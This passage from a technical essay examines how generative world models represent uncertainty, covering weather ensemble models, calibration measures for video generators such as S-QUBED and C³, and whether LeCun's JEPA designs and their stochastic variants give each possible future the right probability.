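Alet and colleagues suspect that the shared random numbers are the reason. With only 32 of them for 87 million outputs, the network can't vary each location independently, so learning how the locations are connected may be the easiest way to get all the separate forecasts right. This isn't guaranteed, because a single random number could place the ball on the left when it is negative and on the right when it is positive, but it could just as well produce two balls when it is positive and none when it is negative. The experiments somewhat support the explanation,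 because even a smaller, single FGN model, trained on one step at a time, beat GenCast on almost every measure.

FGN also shows that a model can forecast well without a probability density. For a given starting point, one model's possible outputs form a surface with at most 32 dimensions in a space of 87 million dimensions. This surface has no volume, so the model has no density over the full space. Log loss therefore can't be used to score it, but scores based on samples still work.

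The design has some flaws. Some humidity maps showed faint honeycomb patterns, possibly because the design uses too few random numbers. One of the trained models also became unstable in long forecasts, so the researchers replaced it.

### Forecasts in 2026

*WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026), the newest model in this line, produces a 64-member ensemble, starts a new forecast every hour and predicts surface weather on a 0.1-degree grid. It uses two separately trained models instead of four, and its larger networks made it harder to keep the spread wide enough. A network learns how much spread it needs from its errors on the training data, but it makes larger errors on new weather, so its ensembles are too narrow.

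Rasp and colleagues counter this with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. In training, all members of an ensemble have the same parts switched off, so the network must learn to produce the spread it needs without relying on dropout. In real forecasts, each member has different parts switched off, which adds to the spread the network learned to produce. The researchers found this important for keeping the ensemble wide enough.

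Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports on a version of FGN that also learned from historical records of nearly 5,000 storms. On cyclones from 2023 and 2024, its predictions of tracks, intensity and wind structure had a lead-time advantage of more than a day over those of other leading models. In 2026, the developers raised its ensemble from 50 members to 1,000, so an event with a probability of 1% will almost always appear in some of them. Adding members makes the estimate of the model's own probability more precise, but it doesn't correct that probability if it is wrong.

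*The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that, by early September 2026, DeepMind's hurricane model had the most accurate track forecasts of all publicly available models in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. It also beat the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center. These results show accuracy but not calibration, because a track error compares a single predicted position with the real one.

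GenCast has also passed a harder test of its distributions, on a task far from the one it was trained for. *Seasonal forecasting using the GenCast probabilistic machine learning model* (2026) describes four-month runs with externally supplied sea surface temperatures. In two years with strong El Niño or La Niña conditions, the model's rainfall distributions shifted in the appropriate directions, but two years are too few to measure calibration.

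### Why weather is easier to check

Researchers can check weather models against decades of recorded weather, and they can soon compare each new forecast with what happened. The temperature two metres above Paris is the same quantity, in the same unit, in every forecast, so researchers can collect thousands of forecasts of it and count how often the outcome fell within the predicted range. They also agree on how to score forecasts, and weather services used many of these scores long before neural networks. These methods work without a finite list of possible outcomes.

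The recorded outcomes used to score weather models are partly estimates. Price and colleagues followed standard practice and compared each model with the reconstruction of the weather that matches its own starting data. This comparison does not reward a model for representing uncertainty about the current weather, so an ensemble with no spread would score best on a forecast only minutes ahead. The researchers also left rainfall out of their main results because they did not trust the data. *WeatherNext 3* reduces the dependence on reconstructions by learning directly from station measurements, and its developers kept 5% of the land stations out of training to test it on unfamiliar places.

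The tests also cover only some aspects of the joint distribution, which people chose because they matter: single locations, regional averages and maxima, wind power and cyclone tracks.

### Vague prompts and missing knowledge

Video has no comparable set of standard quantities. A pixel's brightness has a unit, but what the pixel shows changes from one video to the next. In *How Confident are Video Models?*, Mei, Shorinwa and Majumdar (2025) made what they believe was the first attempt to measure the uncertainty of video generators. To illustrate the problem, they asked a model for a video of "Jeff Einstein" on a beach, and it showed Albert Einstein.

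Their method, S-QUBED, tries to separate vagueness in the prompt from lack of knowledge in the model:

1. A language model turns the prompt into ten more specific ones. "A cat doing something" might become "a cat eating on a couch" or "a black cat jumping".
2. An embedding network turns each specific prompt into a vector. The entropy of a distribution fitted to these vectors measures the vagueness, which the researchers call aleatoric uncertainty.
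3. The video model generates ten videos for each specific prompt, and another network turns these into vectors. Their entropy, averaged over the ten prompts, measures the lack of knowledge, or epistemic uncertainty.
4. The sum of the two entropies is the total uncertainty.

The method needs only the finished videos, so it also works for closed models. But the sum of the two entropies is the joint entropy of the specific prompt and the video, although the paper's proof asserts that it is the entropy of the videos alone. Suppose a prompt becomes "a cat on a sofa" half the time and "a cat on a couch" the other half, and both always lead to the same video. The video is then certain, but if the two prompts count as separate outcomes, the sum is still one bit. The effect is probably smaller in practice, because the two prompts have similar vectors. The two entropies also come from different vector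 spaces, so their relative weight depends on the choice of embedding networks.

The label "lack of knowledge" is also doubtful. If the specific prompt describes a ball rolling towards a post but doesn't mention a direction, a perfect video model should show the ball going left in some videos and right in others. S-QUBED would count this variation as epistemic uncertainty. Conversely, a model that showed Albert Einstein in every video of "Jeff Einstein" would seem to have little epistemic uncertainty, just as a language model that always gives the same wrong answer has a semantic entropy of zero.

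### Ranking is not calibration

The researchers used Kendall's rank correlation instead of the expected calibration error (ECE) because a generated video is rarely just right or wrong. The correlation is based on whether, in each pair of prompts, the one with higher uncertainty has less accurate videos. For example, if four prompts, ordered from lowest to highest uncertainty, have accuracies of 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.5, five of the six pairs are in the desired order, so the correlation is (1 − 5)/6 = −0.67. A perfect ranking would give −1.

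This measures whether uncertainty helps tell good videos from bad ones, but it doesn't measure calibration in the usual sense. For example, a forecaster who says 15% when the chance of rain is 30%, and 30% when it is 60%, ranks the days correctly but gets every probability wrong.

To measure accuracy, the researchers compared generated and real videos with CLIP, a network that represents the content of images and text. They chose it after testing four measures on ten prompts that people had ranked by vagueness, because only the CLIP score fell significantly as vagueness rose. The main experiment used Cosmos-Predict2, an open video model from Nvidia, and prompts from two video collections. At 100 videos per prompt, the total of about 40,000 videos corresponds to roughly 400 prompts. (Google's Veo 3 allowed too few videos per month for such a test.)

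The correlations between uncertainty and accuracy were all negative, as hoped. These are the confidence levels at which the researchers could rule out a correlation of zero:

| | Panda-70M | VidGen-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Total uncertainty | 99% | 89.9% |
| Vagueness of the prompt | 94.5% | 92.3% |
| Lack of knowledge | 98.3% | 91.7% |

Only two of the six correlations are significant at the usual 95% level. The significance levels also don't show how strong the correlations are, since a weak correlation can be highly significant with enough prompts. S-QUBED's total uncertainty probably contains some information about accuracy, but the evidence that it separates the two sources of uncertainty is weak.

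### Predicting the error in each part of a video

Two months later, *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presented C³, which does give probabilities that can be checked. It works with a video model that takes a camera image and a robot's planned movements and generates what the camera should see next. A second network, the probe, uses the video model's internal vectors to predict, for each small part of the compressed video, the probability that the difference from the real video will be below some threshold.

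This turns a continuous error into a yes-or-no event, so the researchers could train the probe with the Brier score or log loss, as they would a model that forecasts rain. One version of the probe uses a fixed threshold, another takes any threshold as an input, and a third sorts the errors into bins and uses a softmax to give each bin a probability. The probabilities can also be shown as a coloured map of the video, which in the paper's examples highlights objects that appear from nowhere or change shape.

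The version with a variable threshold had an ECE of 0.073 on DROID, a varied collection of robot videos, and the largest gap in any confidence bin was 0.174. The researchers then recorded 50 trajectories on a real robot under unfamiliar conditions, ten each with changes to the background, lighting, clutter, target object and gripper. The ECE was 0.100 and the largest gap 0.171, so the probabilities remained fairly well calibrated even where the videos became visibly worse. However, the theory behind the method guarantees calibration only on data like the training data, and 50 trajectories in one toy kitchen cover few of the ways conditions can change.

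A probe can have a low calibration error without being able to tell good parts of a video from bad ones, since even a constant forecast can be calibrated. The researchers therefore also measured the rank correlation between confidence and actual error on Bridge, another collection of robot videos. It was −0.373 with a fixed threshold and only −0.172 with a variable one. For the softmax version, the correlation was positive at first, meaning that confidence was higher where the error was larger, and fell to −0.130 when the researchers restricted the analysis to small errors.

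Generating several videos from the same input and measuring how much they differ worked about as well as C³. In a separate comparison, this variation correlated with the error at 0.42, while C³'s confidence correlated with it at −0.36. The signs differ because variation measures uncertainty and C³ measures confidence. C³'s main advantage is therefore that it needs only one video.

C³ estimates how likely a generated video is to match reality, which is different from giving a distribution over possible futures. Suppose a ball goes right 70% of the time and left 30% of the time. If a video model always shows it going right, a well-calibrated probe would report 70% confidence. A perfect video model shows the ball going right in 70% of its videos and left in 30%. The probe should report 70% for the videos that go right and 30% for those that go left, which averages 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%.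 The perfect model gets the lower average confidence, even though only its videos show that the ball can go left.

A rank histogram of the ball's real position among many generated continuations would test the distribution directly. A model that always sends the ball to the right would fail this test, even if a probe predicted its errors well.

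## Does predicting abstract representations remove the problem?

Predicting an abstract representation can remove unpredictable details from the task, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty about what remains. If a ball may go left or right, there are still two possible futures after the network discards the camera noise, and the model needs a way to assign each a probability.

LeCun proposes the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts a learned representation of the missing data instead of the data itself. In his conversation with Manyika, he compares this to the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure to its volume, temperature and amount without tracking individual molecules. A JEPA should likewise learn a representation that keeps as much information about the input as possible while leaving out what is unpredictable.

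In the earlier example, camera noise accounted for almost all of a frame's log loss, and the ball's direction accounted for only one bit. A representation that contains only the ball has an advantage, because that one bit is then the whole loss. But the ball's direction is unpredictable too, so a representation without the ball would be even easier to predict. A prediction loss alone doesn't distinguish irrelevant noise from an important event with an uncertain outcome.

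### Energies and collapse

LeCun describes JEPA as an energy-based model, like the one that scored proposed video frames. In JEPA, the energy is the distance between the predicted representation and the representation of a proposed outcome, so a lower energy again means a better fit. In his 2025 slides, LeCun treats probabilistic models as a special case of energy-based models and argues that giving up normalisation leaves more freedom in choosing the energy function and the training loss.

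Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe a video model from Meta that learns in four steps:

1. Hide some patches of a video clip and have an encoder turn the visible ones into vectors.
2. Have a second encoder turn the complete clip into vectors.
3. Have a predictor use the first encoder's vectors, and the positions of the hidden patches, to predict the second encoder's vectors for those patches.
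4. Measure the distance between the predicted and actual vectors, and adjust the first encoder and the predictor to reduce it.

The easiest way to bring this distance to zero is for both encoders to output the same vector for every video, which is called collapse. To counter this, V-JEPA 2 keeps the training signal from adjusting the second encoder directly (a "stop-gradient") and instead updates that encoder's weights as a slow moving average of the first's. Other methods push apart the representations of mismatched pairs, or add a penalty if the entries of the vectors vary too little between inputs.

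Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki (2026), in *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures*, removed the safeguards from I-JEPA, a similar model for images. They then tested how well a simple classifier could use its representations to sort images into 100 classes. The effective rank is roughly the number of independent directions in which the representations vary:

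| Safeguards | Accuracy | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| Moving average and stop-gradient | 61.1% | 187 |
| Stop-gradient only | 21.3% | 35 |
| Neither | 1.3% | 8 |

Without either safeguard, accuracy was close to the 1% expected from guessing.

### Two futures in the new space

*Branch-JEPA* (Song, Xing and colleagues, 2026) points out that the best prediction under squared distance is the mean of the possible representations, just as it is for pixels. If an encoder represents a ball on the left as (1, 0) and a ball on the right as (0, 1), and both outcomes are equally likely, the best prediction is (0.5, 0.5). The energy, which is the squared distance from the prediction, is then 0.5 for each real outcome but zero for any frame whose representation happens to be (0.5, 0.5), so a blend counts as a better match than either outcome that can happen.

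V-JEPA 2 is trained on absolute instead of squared differences, so its best prediction for each entry of the representation is the median of that entry's possible values. As with pixels, these medians can leave out the less likely of two futures, or match none of three equally likely ones.

In special cases, the mean can give the probability of each outcome. If the encoder represents left as (1, 0) and right as (0, 1), and the ball goes right 70% of the time, the mean is (0.3, 0.7), and its squared distance from the actual outcome is the Brier score. But this works only if the encoder gives every outcome its own independent direction, like an entry in a vocabulary, and no single outcome has a representation that lies between the others. JEPA training doesn't ensure either condition.

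One could also convert the energies into probabilities with the Gibbs-Boltzmann formula, which requires normalising over either frames or representations. Normalising over frames is still intractable because it would require encoding every possible frame. Normalising over representations is easy if the energy is a squared distance, because the result is a bell curve around the prediction. *VJEPA* (2026) shows that ordinary JEPA training with squared distance amounts to assuming such a curve with a fixed width. That curve gives a ball on an empty track the same uncertainty as one about to hit a post, and it peaks at the blend of possible outcomes.

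More flexible energy functions would again need an intractable integral, because abstract representations can still be large. For example, the robot version of V-JEPA 2 turns a frame of 196,608 colour values into 360,448 numbers.

### A latent variable for the missing information

LeCun's full design gives the predictor an extra input z, a latent variable that represents whatever the context doesn't reveal. One value of z might produce a prediction that the ball goes left, and another that it goes right. If the energy is the distance to the closest prediction, both real outcomes have zero energy and a blend of the two has more. But both would still have zero energy if the ball went right 99% of the time, so the energies don't measure how likely each outcome is.

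The slides suggest either sweeping z through a set of values or sampling it from a prior, which is a probability distribution chosen or learned in advance. Sweeping shows what could happen, which is enough to plan for the worst case. Planning for the average case requires probabilities for the values of z, and a model with those probabilities is probabilistic, even though it never computes a density over frames.

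The latent variable z also has to be limited. If z can contain a full description of the outcome, the predictor can copy it, and every outcome gets a low energy. Meta AI mentioned the noise in a variational autoencoder (VAE) as one way to limit z, but wrote that no perfect recipe seemed to exist. Giakoumoglou and colleagues note that in practice I-JEPA and V-JEPA use z only to indicate where the hidden patches are, not to represent what they might contain.

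### Prediction and planning with V-JEPA 2

Assran and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video. In one test, a classifier used the model's representations to predict what a person in a kitchen would do next. Its recall-at-5, a measure of how often the right action is among the top five guesses, was 39.7%. This was 44% better than the previous best result. The classifier ranks a fixed list of actions, so the test has the finite set of outcomes that raw video lacks.

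The researchers then trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot video to predict how a robot arm's movements change the representation. To plan, the system encodes a picture of the goal, samples many sequences of movements, and predicts where each would lead. It keeps the sequences that end closest to the goal, samples new ones around them, and repeats this a few times. The robot performs only the first movement before planning again. In two labs absent from the training data, arms controlled this way could reach within 4 centimetres of a target and pick up and place objects.

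This is good evidence that JEPA representations are useful for control, but much weaker evidence that they can handle uncertainty. A robot arm usually moves where its motors send it, and the planner uses new camera images to correct small errors after every step. The planner only has to rank movements by distance, so it needs no probabilities.

### When the average future is misleading

Planning is harder when outcomes are random. In *MDN-VJEPA*, Huang (2026) simulated a robot that passes above or below an obstacle, with probabilities that depend on the situation and the chosen action. The predictor outputs a mixture of Gaussians over future states. The robot hit the obstacle in 56% of cases when the planner used only the mean of this mixture, and in 0.25% when it used the whole mixture from the same trained model. A planner with a single Gaussian also avoided collisions, but its paths were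 about 25% longer because the Gaussian assigned probability to the space between the two routes.

Huang compared the predicted route probabilities with how often the robot took each route and found an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.024. Huang also trained the version used for planning to make its direct forecasts agree with forecasts built up step by step, which raised the average error of the route probabilities from about 2 to 5 percentage points.

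In another experiment, a moving object had three possible futures. A model with a separate mixture for each frame gave accurate probabilities at every time step, but 99.6% of its sampled trajectories jumped between futures at least once. This is the same problem as with the two pixels that are each right half the time but together show two balls or none. Choosing one future for the whole sequence eliminated the jumps.

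The predictors in these experiments worked on simulated states or on a fixed representation of simple videos, and none used a learned encoder. The results therefore show that mixtures are useful, but not whether a JEPA would learn a representation in which different futures remain distinct.

### Six futures for a car

Song and colleagues tested a learned representation on real traffic. Branch-JEPA observes a road user for five seconds and predicts six representations of the next six seconds, each with a weight from a softmax. A decoder turns each representation into a trajectory. The researchers scored the whole set with the energy score and sorted the trajectories into four events (stop, straight, left and right) to compute a Brier score. These are the results for 24,988 scenes, where lower is better:

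| | Energy score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| One representation, one trajectory | 2.84 | 0.121 |
| One representation, six trajectories | 2.11 | 0.096 |
| Six representations, one trajectory each | 2.08 | 0.092 |

About 95% of the improvement in the energy score came simply from predicting six trajectories, and only 5% came from separating the futures in representation space. The weights also mattered little, since giving all six futures the same weight raised the energy score only to 2.10. Branch-JEPA therefore shows that a JEPA benefits from predicting a distribution, but provides little evidence that using abstract representations improves that distribution.

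### Sampling the latent variable

Giakoumoglou and colleagues give z a proper distribution in S-JEPA, which works like a VAE but predicts representations instead of pixels. During training, one network receives both the visible and hidden parts of an image and outputs a bell curve for z. Another receives only the visible part and learns to output a similar curve. To make predictions, the model samples z from the second network's curve.

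After a separate decoder turned the samples into pictures, they differed about four times as much in ambiguous regions as in regions such as sky or grass. To test calibration, the researchers fitted a bell curve to 50 samples for each entry of the predicted vectors, then checked how often the true value fell below the curve's 5% point, its 10% point and so on up to 95%.

| | Average gap between stated and observed frequency |
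|---|---|
| I-JEPA, which makes a single prediction | 0.24 |
| S-JEPA | 0.18 |
| S-JEPA after rescaling the spread on other images | 0.07 |

Any single prediction that is too high half the time gets the same figure as I-JEPA, because all of its "percentiles" are the same number. The 0.18 is a modest improvement on that, and the samples were too close together. Rescaling helped a lot, but the test still checks each entry separately, so it can't detect wrong combinations of entries. S-JEPA's uncertainty also matched the location of errors in an image only weakly, with an average rank correlation of 0.16.

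Other variants reintroduce more generative modeling. *EpicWorldModel* (2026) replaces the predictor with flow matching. The paper's example is a robot that turns right and wrongly "sees" a fridge because the fridge was on the right in the training data. *Gaussian Joint Embeddings For Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) fits a joint distribution to the representations of context and target. If that distribution is a single Gaussian, its predictions have the same spread in every context, so the spread can't show which situations are more uncertain.

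*Var-JEPA* (Gögl and Yau, 2026) argues that the divide between JEPA and generative models is mostly rhetorical, and so adds decoders that reconstruct the data. Its tests on tabular data use the uncertainty estimates to discard the most uncertain cases. This checks how well the estimates rank cases, but not whether they are calibrated.

### What models learn from predicting details

LeCun also assumes that predicting every detail is a poor way to learn about the world. The weather models are a strong counterexample, since they predict millions of raw quantities and still give well-calibrated forecasts. Video generators also learn useful structure. The C³ probe, for instance, could estimate from a generator's internal vectors which parts of a video were likely to be wrong.

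For still images, Giakoumoglou and colleagues list results for I-JEPA and the masked autoencoder (MAE), which reconstructs hidden pixels. These are the accuracies of simple classifiers that use the representations of the largest version of each:

| Task | MAE | I-JEPA |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects (ImageNet) | 77.2% | 79.3% |
| Recognising objects (CIFAR-100) | 77.3% | 87.5% |
| Counting objects | 90.5% | 86.7% |
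| Judging distance | 72.4% | 72.4% |

I-JEPA was better than MAE at recognising objects, with 300 passes through the training data against MAE's 1,600, but MAE was better at counting them. So which details are irrelevant depends on the task. However, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*, found that predicting representations was more robust than predicting the input when observations were unpredictable and planning tasks were difficult, which is the situation LeCun designed JEPA for.

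### Two ends of one spectrum?

In the opinion paper *From Tokens to States*, Dubois (2026) rejects the either-or choice between language models and JEPA. A world model predicts how a state changes after an action. Dubois argues that a language model fits this definition if the state is the text so far and the only action is adding a token. Some models fall between ordinary language models and JEPA, predicting several tokens at once, a summary of the text to come, or the network's own next internal vector.

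Dubois also argues that LeCun confuses a model's outputs with what it represents internally. A transformer trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, for example, represents the positions of the pieces so clearly that a simple probe can read them with over 99% accuracy.

Dubois considers the last step the costly change, because JEPA needs data that record which action caused which change. V-JEPA 2 weakens this claim, as it learned from a million hours of video without recorded actions and needed them only for the last 62 hours. The architectures may form a spectrum, but the method for expressing uncertainty changes abruptly at an earlier step, where the target becomes a continuous vector and the softmax no longer applies. Dubois acknowledges that this step may require "diffusion-style output heads".

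Some researchers combine token prediction with JEPA. *LLM-JEPA* (Huang et al., 2026) reports that a JEPA objective for language models clearly outperformed standard training on several datasets. *Semantic Tube Prediction*, by Huang, LeCun and Balestriero, uses a JEPA-style penalty to help language models learn from less data, so LeCun's own work includes improving models that predict tokens.

### Evidence that could separate the views

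Existing comparisons mostly measure how useful a representation is, not whether a model gives each future the right probability. Assran and colleagues compared V-JEPA 2 with a video generator, Nvidia's Cosmos, on robot planning. But the two models differ in size and training data, and Cosmos generates compressed vectors instead of raw pixels, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of abstraction.

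A better test would be to train two models, a video generator and a JEPA with a sampled latent variable, on the same clips with the same amount of computation. Each would then produce many continuations of new clips in which a ball goes left or right with known probabilities. If abstraction helps with uncertainty, the proportions of left and right in the JEPA's continuations should be closer to the true probabilities than the generator's, especially when the clips contain a lot of irrelevant noise. One classifier would read the ball's direction from the JEPA's vectors, and another would read it from the generated videos. Researchers would have to check both classifiers on real clips first, because the direction can't be recovered from the JEPA's vectors if its representation leaves out the ball.
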